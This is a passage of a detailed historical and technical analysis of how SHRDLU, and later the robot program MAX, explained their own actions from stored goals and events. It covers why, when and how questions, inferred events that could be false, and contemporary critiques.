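The two series can also end differently. SHRDLU's last answer, "because you asked me to", cites a past request and gives no further aim. Anscombe discusses almost the same answer, "because he told me to", and asks what makes it a reason and not just a cause, like a noise that makes someone jump. She suggests that people can argue with a reason. Asked "But why do what he says?", the person may reply that the man is his father, or has done a lot for him. SHRDLU can't reply in this way, because nothing lies above the symbol for a user's command, and the program has no goal of being helpful that carrying out commands would serve.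 By Anscombe's test, its last answer is closer to a cause than its first four are.

### Why this green cube and not the other one?

A user might also ask why SHRDLU used :B7, the green cube with nothing on it, rather than :B3, which had the red pyramid on it.

"Why" questions of this kind are very common, and perhaps all of them are like this. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists who study explanation think that every "why" question means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, called the foil, is what the person expected instead. People often leave the foil unstated. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most researchers who build programs that explain themselves rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and proposed that they learn from the social sciences.

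SHRDLU's "why" procedure starts from an event and doesn't consider a foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. Its answers work well enough when the foil is not doing the thing at all. "To clean off the red cube" explains why SHRDLU got rid of the pyramid rather than leaving it alone. But if someone asks why it put :B7 on the red block rather than :B3, the procedure can only follow the reason link from that event and answer "to stack up" the three objects. That doesn't explain the choice, because the same purpose would have applied to the other cube.

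A good answer would name a relevant difference between the two cubes. *Explainable AI* takes this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the event. SHRDLU would only need to say "the other one had a pyramid on it."

The program did use this difference. When a command leaves the choice of object open, SHRDLU's language programs pass on a description, such as "a green cube", instead of the name of an object. A theorem called TC-FINDCHOOSE then looks for an object that fits the description and has certain desirable properties, such as, in Winograd's examples, supporting nothing and being near the hand. If no object has them all, the theorem gradually drops these extra requirements, but it always keeps those in the user's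 command. The theorem for #STACKUP presumably specified objects with clear tops. SHRDLU then stored which cube it used, but not the properties that led TC-FINDCHOOSE to choose it.

SHRDLU couldn't be sure of the reason afterwards from its log of positions. The log shows that :B3 had a pyramid on it at the time and :B7 didn't, but it also shows that the cubes were in different places, so one of them may have been nearer to the hand. A program that looked for differences after the event would find several, and the log doesn't record which one decided the choice. The program might well pick the pyramid and be right, but its explanation would be plausible, and faithful only by luck. To be sure, it would have to consult the theorem, and Winograd says that the system has no way of looking into the details of its programs.

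SHRDLU also had to choose between a green cube and a pyramid, and it made this second choice on different grounds. When a command offers alternatives joined by "or", the program tries them in order, moving to the second only if the first fails, without comparing how well they suit the task. So SHRDLU used a cube because the user had typed "a green cube" first. A person watching the screen would probably think of a better reason, such as that a cube makes a steadier stack.

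*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes these questions, where the foil never happened, from questions that compare two things that did. A user could ask why SHRDLU cleared off the red cube before moving it but didn't clear off the green one. SHRDLU has stored more of what it needs to answer this question. The event list contains a #CLEARTOP event for :B1 and none for :B7, and the log shows that only :B1 had something on it. But the program would need a new routine to compare the two cases, and the events still wouldn't include the connection between grasping and clear tops.

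None of this is a fundamental objection to explaining actions from a goal tree, because Winograd could have made SHRDLU store the options it rejected. TC-FINDCHOOSE could have added a note to the event, listing the objects it examined and the requirement each one failed. The port by milesd already prints a line when it chooses a block, at the third command of the dialogue, but the line gives only the block's name, without a reason. The notes would take up memory, and they would have to be stored somewhere that PLANNER doesn't erase when it backs up, because SHRDLU tries some options before rejecting them.

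With such notes, SHRDLU could answer a contrastive question by looking up the foil, if it had considered that option. It may have chosen :B7 without examining :B3, if the search stopped at the first cube that met every requirement. For the pyramid, SHRDLU would have no rejection to record, and the faithful answer would be that it had found a suitable cube and never considered a pyramid.

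## "When did you pick it up?": an inferred event and how the record could be wrong

SHRDLU's answer at line 27, "to get rid of it", comes from a stored event for picking up the green pyramid. SHRDLU created that event only at line 26, because the user asked when it had picked the pyramid up. The pickup itself happened during command 17, and two more commands came between it and the question.

By then SHRDLU had picked up the green pyramid twice, first while building the stack and again for command 21. After building the stack, it put the red cube on the other large green cube (command 20) and put the green pyramid back on top of the red cube (command 21). At line 25 the user refers to command 21, asking whether SHRDLU had touched any pyramid "before you put the green one on the little cube". SHRDLU answers that it had touched the green one. At line 26 the user asks "when did you pick it up?",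 meaning the first time, and SHRDLU correctly answers that it was while stacking up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube.

### Which pick-up the user meant

SHRDLU represents the time of each clause as a structure with four parts: the tense, a marker for whether the verb describes something in progress, and two limits, either of which can be empty. Winograd left out future and hypothetical events, so the limits are just readings of SHRDLU's clock. He gives the example of an event, number 23, that started at time 3 and ended at time 7:

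| Clause | Time structure | What the action must do |
|---|---|---|
| You hit it during event 23 | (PAST) NIL 3 7 | Begin after 3 and end before 7 |
| You were hitting it during event 23 | (PAST) T 7 3 | Begin before 7 and end after 3 |

NIL marks an action considered as a whole, and T marks one in progress. An action in progress only has to overlap the event, so the two limits change places.

At line 25, "before" sets only the second limit. SHRDLU finds the #PUTON event from command 21 and uses its time as the limit, so anything it touched later doesn't count. Line 26 mentions no time, but when two sentences in a row are in the past tense and the second gives no time, SHRDLU reuses the time from the first. It therefore looks for when it picked up the pyramid before command 21, and only the pick-up in command 17 fits. Without this rule, SHRDLU could easily have answered about command 21,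 which was more recent.

Command 21 is easy to overlook. Van Bergen leaves it out when he lists the earlier exchanges that matter for line 27, and without it SHRDLU seems to have picked up the pyramid only once.

### Rebuilding an earlier scene

SHRDLU uses the same time structures to answer questions about how the scene used to look. Winograd put a time placeholder in the dictionary definitions of words such as "contain", which is defined as (#CONTAIN #1 #2 \*TIME). If a question is about the present, SHRDLU deletes the placeholder and looks for a matching fact in the database. If it is about the past, SHRDLU fills in the time structure, and PLANNER calls a theorem that works from the log of positions instead. The names of these theorems begin with TCT-.

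At line 34 the user asks what the red cube supported before SHRDLU started to clean it off. Winograd doesn't print the theorem for this question, but his description of the TCT- theorems implies steps like these:

1. Find the event in which SHRDLU cleared off the red cube, and take its starting time.
2. Set a goal of finding an object that the cube supported before that time.
3. Look up where the objects were then, using the last position recorded for each one up to that time.
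4. Work out from the positions and sizes which object was resting on the cube.

In the opening scene, the red cube's lower front left corner is at (100 100 0) and the green pyramid's is at (100 100 100). The pyramid is directly above the cube, and neither had moved when SHRDLU began to clear off the cube.

SHRDLU's answer, "the green pyramid", is right, but it is weak evidence that the program rebuilt the earlier scene. After command 21 the green pyramid was back on the red cube, so SHRDLU would have given the same answer if it had ignored the time and looked at the current scene.

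Line 35 has the same problem. The user says that there were five blocks to the left of the box "then", and SHRDLU finds four. Only the red cube had moved since, and it was still to the left of the box, on top of a green cube, so the current scene would have given the same four. A better test would have been to ask what the red cube had supported just after SHRDLU cleaned it off, when the right answer was nothing. The evidence that SHRDLU could rebuild past scenes therefore comes from Winograd's account of the theorems rather than from these two answers.

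### "While", "before", "just now" and "never"

SHRDLU's clock counts motions, so the program can't give a time of day. It answers "when" questions by relating one action to another:

| What the user asks about | SHRDLU's reply |
|---|---|
| Something it did as part of a larger command | WHILE I WAS, followed by that command in the "-ing" form |
| A whole command | BEFORE, followed by the next command |
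| A command it has only just carried out | JUST NOW |
| Something it has no record of doing | NEVER |

Picking up the pyramid was part of command 17, so SHRDLU names the stack. Winograd doesn't say how the program gets from the pick-up to the command. It could follow the reason links to the top or look for a command whose start and end times enclose the event. For the green pyramid, both methods lead to the #STACKUP event.

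"While" doesn't work if the user asks about the command itself, because SHRDLU would have to say that it built the stack while it was building the stack. It names the next command instead. At line 26, that would have been command 20, putting the red cube on the green one. Right after command 17, there was no later command to name, so SHRDLU would have answered "just now". Its clock doesn't advance between commands, so it would presumably have given the same answer however long the user waited before asking.

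These replies are true but not equally informative. "While" places an event between the start and end of a command, whereas "before" gives only the latest time it could have happened. Everything SHRDLU did at the start of the session also happened before command 20, so a user who doesn't know that SHRDLU always names the next command after an event can't tell how much earlier the event was.

Winograd lists "never" as a fixed reply without saying exactly when SHRDLU uses it, but it is fairly clear that SHRDLU gives this reply when it fails to find an event. That makes it the riskiest of the four, because it is true only if SHRDLU would have found the event had it happened, and SHRDLU doesn't store most of its pick-ups.

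### How SHRDLU infers a pick-up

SHRDLU stores no pick-up when it moves an object for some other purpose, so it has to infer one later from the fact that it put the object somewhere. The theorem that makes this inference is TCTE-PICKUP. (The last T and the E in the prefix mean that its goal includes a time and the name of an event.) It first looks for a stored #PICKUP of the object that fits the time. SHRDLU had never picked up the green pyramid as a command in its own right, so there was none. The theorem then goes through the event list one event at a time, checking that:

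1. the event is a #PUTON or a #GET-RID-OF;
2. it happened at the right time;
3. SHRDLU did it to the object in question.

If a check fails, PLANNER backs up and tries the next event.

Once the theorem has found an event, it makes up a new event name and gives it the type #PICKUP. One short line of code then supplies the reason:

```
(PUTPROP $?EV $?EVENT (QUOTE WHY))
```

This line records the event the theorem found as the reason for the new event. In this case the theorem found the event of getting rid of the pyramid, so SHRDLU says at line 27 that it picked up the pyramid to get rid of it. The theorem also adds the pick-up to the event list and the database, after which SHRDLU can treat it like any other event.

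SHRDLU works out this reason afterwards, but the reason matches what happened rather than merely sounding plausible. To put an object somewhere, SHRDLU must first set a goal to grasp it, unless it is already holding the object. The event that the theorem found was in fact above that goal in the goal tree.

### Two suitable events and a missing type

Two events pass the theorem's checks, because SHRDLU got rid of the pyramid (E8) by putting it on the table (E9). If SHRDLU had stored the pick-up at the time, it would have recorded E9, the nearest remembered goal above the pick-up, as the reason, and it would have answered "to put it on the table".

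The order of the event list probably explains why it didn't. TCTE-PICKUP adds its new event to the front of the list. If MEMOREND, the function that stores events when a theorem finishes, does the same, then E8 comes before E9, because a goal finishes after its subgoals, and the theorem would find E8 first. Both answers would have been true. "To get rid of it" tells the user more, but SHRDLU seems to have given that answer only because E8 came first in the list.

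Winograd writes that TCTE-PICKUP looks at several types of event, "like #PUTON and #PUTIN", but the printed code leaves out #PUTIN, the goal of putting something in a box. SHRDLU put the blue block in the box at command 3. If TCTE-PICKUP ignored #PUTIN events, SHRDLU would find no sign that it had ever picked up the blue block, and would presumably answer "never" if a user asked when it had done so.

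The dialogue happens to test this. At line 43 the user names the biggest block "superblock", and at line 44 asks whether SHRDLU has picked it up since they began. SHRDLU says yes. Line 46 shows that superblock must be the blue block. There, SHRDLU lists everything to the right of the red pyramid, including the box and the blue pyramid, which sits on the blue block inside the box. The blue block must also be to the right, so it must be on the list, and the only blocks listed are the red cube and superblock.

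Nothing in the dialogue suggests that SHRDLU had moved the blue block since command 3, so the answer at line 44 had to come from that command. Either the program behind the dialogue searched for #PUTIN events, as Winograd describes, or its theorem for #PUTIN set a #PUTON or #GET-RID-OF subgoal. Otherwise, the printed search would have given the wrong answer.

The inferred event's times aren't quite accurate either. TCTE-PICKUP uses the ending time of the event it found as both the start and the end of the pick-up. The record therefore shows SHRDLU picking up the green pyramid in an instant, at the moment it finished getting rid of it. This makes no difference at line 26, since that moment still falls within command 17. But if the user had asked whether SHRDLU picked up the pyramid before letting go of it, the answer could have been no.

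### A block already in the hand

SHRDLU can also infer a pick-up that never happened. This case and the two that follow come from reading Winograd's printed code and his description of it, not from running the program.

TCTE-PICKUP assumes that SHRDLU had to pick up anything it put down, but the object may already have been in its hand. This happens early in the dialogue. SHRDLU picks up a big red block at command 1 and is still holding it at command 3, which is to put a taller block in the box. (The port by milesd chooses :B10, the blue block.) To free its hand, SHRDLU sets the goals #GET-RID-OF and #PUTON for the red block as usual. The theorem for #PUT requires the red block to be in the hand, and it already is, so SHRDLU doesn't have to pick it up.

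Suppose the user then asks whether SHRDLU picked up the red block while it was putting the blue one in the box. SHRDLU has a stored #PICKUP for the red block, but it belongs to command 1, so it fails the time check. The search continues and finds that SHRDLU got rid of the red block during command 3. TCTE-PICKUP infers a pick-up from that, and SHRDLU answers yes. If the user asks why, it says "to get rid of it".

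Both answers are false. SHRDLU had picked up the block earlier, and it did so because the user had told it to. The theorem has also stored the false event, which could affect the answers to later questions.

The error would have been easy to prevent. TC-GRASP, the theorem for grasping, checks whether the object is already in the hand, but it uses a fact that describes only the present, and SHRDLU keeps no history of what it has held. TCTE-PICKUP could have checked for an earlier #PICKUP of the same object and whether SHRDLU had put the object down since then. Storing every #GRASP would also have worked.

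At line 26 the assumption was correct. The green pyramid was sitting on the red cube when SHRDLU needed to move it, so it can't have been in the hand.

### An arm that drops the pyramid

SHRDLU stores its events while planning, before the hand moves. When the hand starts the first movement of command 17, the event list already records that SHRDLU has built the stack. The database and the log of positions already show every object where the plan will leave it.

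In the simulation this is safe, because the hand on the screen always carries out the plan exactly. Winograd explains that he designed the blocks world more to give the system something to talk about than to simulate a robot realistically.

A real arm might drop the green pyramid on its way to the table, and the program wouldn't detect it. SHRDLU's record would still place the pyramid at the planned spot. SHRDLU would also say it had put the pyramid there, and any past scene it rebuilt from the log would contain the same mistake. Backtracking in PLANNER wouldn't help, because it removes steps from a plan and doesn't put a fallen pyramid back.

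The recorded reason for the pick-up would still be right. SHRDLU did lift the pyramid to get rid of it, just as someone who drops a cup on the way to the sink did pick it up to wash it. An event records both what SHRDLU did and why, and an accident would make only the first part wrong. To keep its record of what it did accurate, a real robot would need to look at the scene after each movement and store the event only if the movement had worked.

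### A label typed by hand

The type of a stored event depends on what the programmer typed. In the printed theorems, the programmer writes the pattern for the event separately from the goal, although Winograd's description of MEMOREND as adding a name to the original goal suggests an automatic process. The event and the goal can therefore differ. The theorem that clears a space, for example, achieves a #FINDSPACE goal and records it as #MAKESPACE. That label is more informative than the goal, but the program would record a mistaken label just as easily.

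Suppose Winograd had typed #CLEARTOP by mistake at the end of the theorem for #GET-RID-OF. During command 17 the hand would have made exactly the same movements, but E8 would now say that SHRDLU had cleared the top of the green pyramid. At line 26, TCTE-PICKUP would pass over E8 and find E9 instead. If the user kept asking why, the first three answers would be:

| Answer | True or false |
|---|---|
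| To put it on the table | True |
| To clean off the green pyramid | False, because nothing was on it |
| To clean off the red cube | True |

The false answer sounds no worse than the others, and only someone who knew the scene or read the theorem would catch it.

A wrongly labelled event doesn't change the movements, because PLANNER distinguishes events from facts about the scene. The mistaken record would be (#CLEARTOP E8 :B2), while the goal of clearing the pyramid is (#CLEARTOP :B2). The extra name, E8, keeps the two from matching, so SHRDLU would never skip a job because of the mistaken record.

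There is an exception when the user identifies an object by referring to the past. At line 7 the user mentions the block "which I told you to pick up", and SHRDLU uses its memory of events to work out which block that is. If a command contained the same phrase, a wrong label on the pick-up could make SHRDLU move the wrong block or say that it didn't understand.

### What the answers depended on

None of these errors affected lines 26 and 27. Both answers were true because SHRDLU wasn't already holding the pyramid, the simulated hand followed the plan, and "to get rid of it" agrees with what the theorems do. SHRDLU didn't check any of this, and under other conditions the same code would have produced false answers in the same confident form.

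It should now be possible to test at least the case of the block in the hand by running SHRDLU, typing commands 1 and 3, and then asking about the red block. In a mailing-list thread, *SHRDLU and MicroPlanner* (2024), Eric Swenson explains that anyone who rebuilds ITS, the operating system SHRDLU originally ran on, now gets the program's sources and a working copy. But the surviving code dates from after the dialogue, so a correct answer might only mean that Winograd had since fixed the problem.

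## "How did you do it?" and the questions SHRDLU could not answer

By line 31, five "why" questions have taken the user to the top of the goal tree, where SHRDLU says it built the stack because the user asked it to. At line 32 the user goes back down the tree by asking "how did you do it?" SHRDLU answers with six steps: it put a large red block on the table, let go of the block, put a large green cube on it, let go of the green cube, put the red cube on the green one, and let go of the red cube.

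Winograd describes the procedure for "how" questions in a few sentences. Put together with his account of events, it comes to this:

1. Work out which event the question refers to. Here "it" means the event in the user's previous question, which was building the stack.
2. Find the stored events whose reason links lead to that event.
3. Reply with BY and a description of each one, in the order they happened, with the verbs in the "-ing" form.
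4. If there are no such events, reply "I CAN'T ANALYZE HOW."

Finding the events takes more searching than answering a "why" question. A reason link leads from an event up to the goal it served, and Winograd mentions no link leading back down, so SHRDLU presumably searches the event list for every event whose reason is the stack. In the reconstruction of command 17, these are E2 to E6 and E11.

The answer covers only one level of the tree. Getting rid of the green pyramid is two levels further down, so SHRDLU leaves it out, even though the user has just asked several questions about it. Anyone who followed the six steps would reach the red cube and find the green pyramid still on top of it.

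### "It" and "that cube"

Winograd also prints the answer SHRDLU would have given without pronouns. In it, the program puts "a large red block" on the table, lets go of "a large red block", and puts "a large green cube" on "a large red block". Winograd asks how many blocks and cubes there are supposed to be. If every "a" introduces a new object, a reader could count seven objects (three red blocks, three green cubes and the red cube), although the stack contains only three.

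SHRDLU avoids this by calling the first object in its answer "it" from then on. If any other object comes up again, SHRDLU puts "that" in front of the noun. The large red block becomes "it", and the green cube becomes "that cube".

Under these rules, SHRDLU doesn't check whether a phrase could fit two objects. The answer ends "THEN PUTTING THE RED CUBE ON THAT CUBE ; THEN LETTING GO OF THAT CUBE." The first "that cube" refers to the green one and the second to the red one. A reader can work this out only by knowing that a hand lets go of what it is holding.

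SHRDLU needed extra information to name these objects. The goal (#UNGRASP) doesn't specify an object, because the hand can hold only one. The event must also have included the object for SHRDLU to say later what it had let go of.

### Asking "how" again

The user doesn't ask a second "how" question, but the reconstructed events show roughly what SHRDLU would have answered. If asked how it put the red cube on the green one, it would have said "by cleaning off the red cube", because clearing off that cube is the only event stored under that goal. The answer is true, but it leaves out lifting the cube and carrying it across, which is most of what the user would want to know.

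If the user had asked how SHRDLU put the green cube on the red block, SHRDLU would have found nothing stored under that goal and said it couldn't analyze how. It used the same theorem to move both cubes, but the red cube happened to have something on it, which gave SHRDLU one more subgoal of a kind it remembered.

Asking how SHRDLU got rid of the pyramid could have gone wrong in a different way. SHRDLU did it by putting the pyramid on the table, and at first that was the only event under that goal. But the user's "when" question at line 26 led SHRDLU to infer a pick-up with the same goal as its reason, and the recorded time of that pick-up is the moment SHRDLU finished getting rid of the pyramid. If the "how" procedure lists everything under a goal in order of time, then from line 26 on SHRDLU would say that it got rid of the pyramid by putting it on the table and then picking it up. Winograd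 doesn't print the code for "how" questions, which may have prevented this.

### "I can't analyze how"

This reply never appears in the dialogue. Winograd gives it as the answer for an event that was "itself a lowest-level goal", and explains that the system cannot analyze the programs it used to achieve such a goal.

"Lowest-level" must mean the lowest level that SHRDLU remembers. Putting the green cube on the red block was far above the bottom of the real goal tree, which continued down to moving the hand. SHRDLU had run the theorems for those lower goals and still had them in memory, in a language that a programmer can read, but it had no routine for reading them itself.

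People are often in a similar position. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, from the MIT laboratory where Winograd did this work, argues that people are not good at describing their own mental processes. Even eloquent descriptions rarely agree with one another or with what people do. The report concludes that skill at self-description doesn't arise by itself and that people have to develop or learn suitable concepts, much as they develop scientific theories.

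Winograd built SHRDLU out of goals and subgoals, so it started with some suitable concepts. It could apply them to particular things it had done, but not to the theorems. Its reply is at least accurate. SHRDLU doesn't make up an explanation, whereas someone who can't say how they balance on a bicycle may well do so.

### Can a pyramid support a pyramid?

Early in the dialogue the user asks three questions about what is possible. At line 9 SHRDLU says that the table can't pick up blocks. Its rules about word meanings allow only animate things to pick something up, so it can answer without looking at the scene. At line 10 it says that a block can support a pyramid, because it finds one that does. At line 11 the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. The question makes sense, but the scene contains no example, and SHRDLU answers "I DON'T KNOW."

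Command 12 then tells it to stack up two pyramids. It tries, fails and says "I CAN'T."

SHRDLU doesn't seem to learn anything from the attempt. If the user had repeated the question after command 12, SHRDLU would have searched again for a pyramid on top of a pyramid, found none and presumably given the same answer. "I CAN'T" is a fixed reply for any command that fails. Ben-Avi points out in the course notes *Shrdlu - Detailed comments* that SHRDLU has no information about why a command has failed. The event list wouldn't supply the reason either, because a theorem that fails partway through leaves no finished event.

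Even a failed attempt wouldn't fully justify answering "no." PLANNER tries every method it has, so the failure would show that SHRDLU couldn't stack two pyramids in that scene. But a command can also fail because there is no room or something is in the way, so SHRDLU would have to find out why the attempt failed to answer the general question.

The explanation is probably a check in the program. The theorem for #PUT calls a function named SUPPORT before it puts an object down, and SUPPORT presumably rejects the point of a pyramid as a resting place. The search for a free space may have ruled it out earlier. Winograd makes the same point in his comment on line 11, saying there is no easy way to tell "without being able to examine the robot's programs." SHRDLU could use the check to refuse the command but not to answer the question.

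### "I can't explain a non-existent event"

At line 44 SHRDLU confirms that it has picked up superblock, the blue block. The user then asks "why did you drop it?" SHRDLU replies that it can't explain a non-existent event, and Winograd comments that the program has no record of dropping any block.

SHRDLU has to find an event before it can give a reason for it, so when a user mistakenly asks about something it never did, it doesn't make up a reason. A program that started from the question and looked for a likely reason could easily have answered that it dropped the block to free its hand.

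But "non-existent" is a stronger claim than "not found". SHRDLU's reply to an unsuccessful search depends on the kind of question:

| Question | What SHRDLU looks for | Reply if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Are there any steeples now? (line 41) | A steeple in the present scene | NO |
| Can a pyramid support a pyramid? (line 11) | An example in the present scene | I DON'T KNOW |
| Why did you drop it? (line 45) | A past event | I CAN'T EXPLAIN A NON-EXISTENT EVENT |

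According to Ben-Avi, the reasoning part of SHRDLU can't distinguish knowing that something is false from not knowing whether it is true, because of the way PLANNER handles negation. The different replies must therefore come from rules about what to type for each kind of question. "No" is a safe answer to the question about steeples, because SHRDLU has complete information about the scene. "Non-existent", like "never", could be wrong because SHRDLU's memory of its actions is incomplete.

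The reply at line 45 was probably right, but that depends on what "drop" means, because SHRDLU had let go of superblock when it put the block in the box at command 3. If dropping a block means letting it fall, SHRDLU had never dropped one. It couldn't have, because #UNGRASP fails unless something is supporting the object. A program that could read its own theorem for #UNGRASP could have answered that it never drops things, but SHRDLU could only report that it had no record of such an event.

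### "How do you build stacks?"

In a section on future work, Winograd writes that SHRDLU should be able to tell people more about itself and how it does things. If asked "How do you build stacks?", it should look at its own programs and turn them into an English description that begins with finding a space and choosing blocks. He thought PLANNER's goals and subgoals were ideal for this.

The simplified theorem for clearing off a block shows what SHRDLU could have gained:

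```
(DEFTHEOREM TC-CLEARTOP
  (THCONSE (X Y) (#CLEARTOP $?X)
    GO (THCOND ((THGOAL (#SUPPORT $?X $_Y))
                (THGOAL (#GET-RID-OF $?Y)
                        (THUSE TC-GET-RID-OF))
                (THGO GO))
               ((THASSERT (#CLEARTOP $?X))))))
```

X is the block to clear. The program looks for something that X supports and calls it Y. If it finds something, it gets rid of Y, returns to the label GO and looks again. Once nothing is left on X, it records in the database that X is clear.

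SHRDLU could have answered "How did you clean off the red cube?" with "by getting rid of the green pyramid". To explain how it cleans off blocks in general, it would need to say something like "I get rid of anything I find on the block, and repeat this until nothing is left." The event from command 17 doesn't show that SHRDLU would have gone on to remove more objects, because there was only one on the cube. Even a hundred such events would only be evidence of a general method, whereas the theorem contains the method itself.

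SHRDLU would still need the event list even if it could read its theorems. TC-GET-RID-OF, for example, doesn't show which of its two options SHRDLU used for the green pyramid. To explain fully how it did something, SHRDLU would need both its general method and a record of the choices it made that time.

One obstacle, according to Winograd, was that SHRDLU could describe particular objects and simple events but couldn't turn an arbitrary PLANNER expression into English. The small program that describes a #PUTON event needs the names of two objects, but a theorem has only variables such as X and Y. SHRDLU would also have needed ways to express repetition and alternatives.

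The question about the pyramids would have been even harder. SUPPORT appears to be an ordinary LISP function that does calculations with positions and sizes, so it lacks the structure of goals and subgoals that Winograd thought ideal. To explain why a pyramid can't support another, the program would have to work out what those calculations mean for a pointed object.

### Whether SHRDLU knew itself

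In his abstract, Winograd credits SHRDLU with "a simple model of its own mentality", which he explains as the ability to remember and discuss its plans and actions as well as carry them out. This claim is fairly modest, and the "why" answers support it. His comment at line 27, that SHRDLU has some understanding of its own motives, is a stronger claim.

Ben-Avi defends SHRDLU more fully, arguing that it has a general model of what it can do, which it uses for planning, and a specific model of what it has done, which it uses for explaining. The planning model lets it think about moving a block without actually moving it, which it must be able to do to plan before acting.

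Ben-Avi then compares SHRDLU with a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that simulated a neurotic patient. Ben-Avi argues that if some of SHRDLU's goals were inaccessible to it, as a repressed wish is to a patient, it would have to say "I don't know" or make up a plausible reason, which might or might not be the real one. According to Ben-Avi, SHRDLU avoids this because it has stored the complete goal tree.

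But SHRDLU stores only selected goals. When a goal is missing, the reason link skips it and the answer is still true, which is neither of the outcomes Ben-Avi predicts. SHRDLU can avoid making up reasons without a complete memory, as long as the goals it has stored really led to the action.

Ben-Avi's praise also has limits. SHRDLU lacks the insight into its own behavior that it would need to learn from its record how to do better. The planning model is also less of a self-description than it sounds. SHRDLU finds out what it can do by running its theorems and seeing whether they succeed, so it could fail to stack two pyramids and still be unable to say whether pyramids can be stacked.

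A more basic objection is that the words make the record seem richer than it is. If a programmer replaced #CLEARTOP with a meaningless symbol everywhere in the program, SHRDLU would make the same movements and give the same answers. "I" is one of a few fixed names SHRDLU uses for unique things in its world, along with "you", "the table", "the box" and "the hand". Nothing in the reason links involves wanting, and an English speaker who hears "motives" will supply most of that word's meaning.

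This objection is right about the words, but it doesn't make the answers false. "To clean off the red cube" names a goal without which SHRDLU would have left the pyramid where it was. In contrast, if a user asked whether it liked the red cube, SHRDLU could answer yes only because Winograd gave it a theorem that proves the robot likes everything. That answer would be empty, because none of the theorems that move blocks, as he describes them, take liking into account.

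Wilks (1976), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the A.I. Paradigm*, doubted how much SHRDLU understood of the words it used. Its definition of "pick up" is a procedure for picking up an object in the blocks world, which wouldn't help anyone understand an ordinary sentence about picking up one's bags from the platform and running for a train. Wilks suggested that SHRDLU's semantics might be about how to organize goals and subgoals in a system that moves simple objects, rather than about natural language at all. This is a severe criticism of a language program, but it applies much less to SHRDLU's explanations, which report goals and subgoals.

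Wilks reported that within about a year Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system on entirely different principles. Winograd had also placed his own program in the first generation of language systems and other people's in the second, according to Wilks, who attributed part of this change to fashion. Wilks wrote that nobody had shown the earlier systems to be fundamentally wrong, and he thought it important to repeat how good SHRDLU was. Winograd's change is evidence that he doubted SHRDLU as a way to understand language, but little evidence of whether he doubted its explanations.

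The forum post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* suggests that people now deny that SHRDLU understood anything mainly because its approach failed in more general situations. If similar programs had later succeeded, people might have called SHRDLU an early example of a machine with understanding. Whether SHRDLU reported its goals correctly is a separate question, because a program can accurately explain why it moved a pyramid even if it is useless outside a world of blocks.

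In the 1991 interview where he described preparing the dialogue line by line, Winograd said that pressure for demonstrations had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages", with too little behind them to work more generally. Preparing the dialogue weakens the evidence from SHRDLU's failures as well as its successes, because Winograd chose to include "I DON'T KNOW" and the reply about the non-existent event. These replies show SHRDLU handling limits he had planned for. A user asking unplanned questions might have seen "I DON'T UNDERSTAND" much more often.

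## Later programs that explained actions from goals: MAX, Winston's block mover and a fire-fighting agent

SHRDLU answered "I don't know" when the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. MAX, a later robot program from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, answered "no" to the same question and gave a reason. *Memory Model for a Robot* (Perkins, 1974) describes MAX. To allow comparison with SHRDLU, Perkins gave MAX the same kind of blocks world and all of Winograd's questions. Perkins also added 22 new questions.

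Perkins typed each question in a code because MAX can't process English. For example, "pick up a big red block" became YOU DO PICKUP BLOCK(COLOR = RED|SIZE = BIG). Perkins added the English wording to the printed dialogue later. The dialogue therefore tests MAX's memory and reasoning, but not whether the program can work out what "it" or a bare "why?" refers to.

### One long list

MAX kept its history in a single numbered list called the Grapevine, to which it added commands, questions, answers, facts, actions and reasons in the order they occurred. Perkins's plan for a complete robot also included visual images in the history, but MAX had no camera.

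Unlike SHRDLU, MAX records every movement of the hand, with coordinates, and normally follows each action with an entry giving the reason. For example, entry 152 shows the hand grasping the green pyramid, and entry 153 gives the reason, which was to take the pyramid off the red cube. The command to build the stack takes up 37 entries, while the reconstruction of SHRDLU's event list has 11 events.

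When the user asks how it built the stack, MAX lists all 15 actions between the command and its "OK". The list includes moving the green pyramid out of the way, which SHRDLU left out of its six steps, so a person could follow it. But six of the 15 lines are mostly coordinates. All the lines are also on one level, so the list doesn't show that the steps with the pyramid were only needed to free the red cube.

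MAX also reports touching three objects while building the stack, whereas SHRDLU reported four. Both counts can be right, because the large red block was already on the table and MAX left it there.

The two programs also answered "when did you pick it up?" differently. MAX gave the later occasion, when it put the green pyramid back on the red cube. SHRDLU answered that it was while building the stack, because it had carried over the time limit from the previous question. When Perkins added the question "when did you first pick it up?", MAX gave the stack-building as well.

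### The imaginary world

SHRDLU planned a command before the hand moved, but only in order to carry it out. MAX can simulate an action without carrying it out. During the simulation, it stores the simulated value of a property next to the real one, so the red cube may temporarily have two locations. It deletes the simulated values afterwards. MAX never has to copy the whole database, and the extra memory it needs depends on how much the simulated scene differs from the real one. It labels the entries it adds to the Grapevine during the simulation as THOUGHT.

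MAX uses this imaginary world for questions about what is possible, but it looks for an example or a past action first. Three of the new questions show the difference:

| Question | Reply | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Could you stack up three red blocks? | YES I IMAGINE I COULD DO THAT | 1.7 seconds |
| Could you pick up a red block? | YES I ALREADY DID THAT | 0.2 seconds |
| Could you stack up three blocks? | YES I ALREADY FIGURED THAT OUT | 0.3 seconds |

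MAX had never stacked three red blocks, so it built the stack in its imaginary world, with the red pyramid on top because it counts pyramids as blocks. It had picked up a red block at the first command. For the third question, it found the imagined stack on the Grapevine and did not have to build it again.

All three answers are "yes", but the user can tell from the wording what kind of evidence MAX has. The label THOUGHT makes this possible. Without it, MAX could have claimed to have already built a stack that it had only imagined. Even "I already did that" is slightly weaker than it sounds, since the scene may have changed since then.

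### Why a pyramid can't stand on a pyramid

MAX found no example of one pyramid on another, so it tried to put one there in the imaginary world. The procedure FIND_SPOT, which looks for a place to put things, rejected the placement. MAX replied: NO BECAUSE BLOCK(SHAPE_OF_TOP = POINTED) NOT SUPPORT ANY OBJECT. The whole process took 0.9 seconds.

MAX could answer this without examining its own programs, which Winograd had thought would be necessary. Perkins wrote each of MAX's main procedures to record the reason on the Grapevine whenever it failed, and found this a great help in debugging. The check for a pointed top came with an explanation, which MAX only had to copy into the reply.

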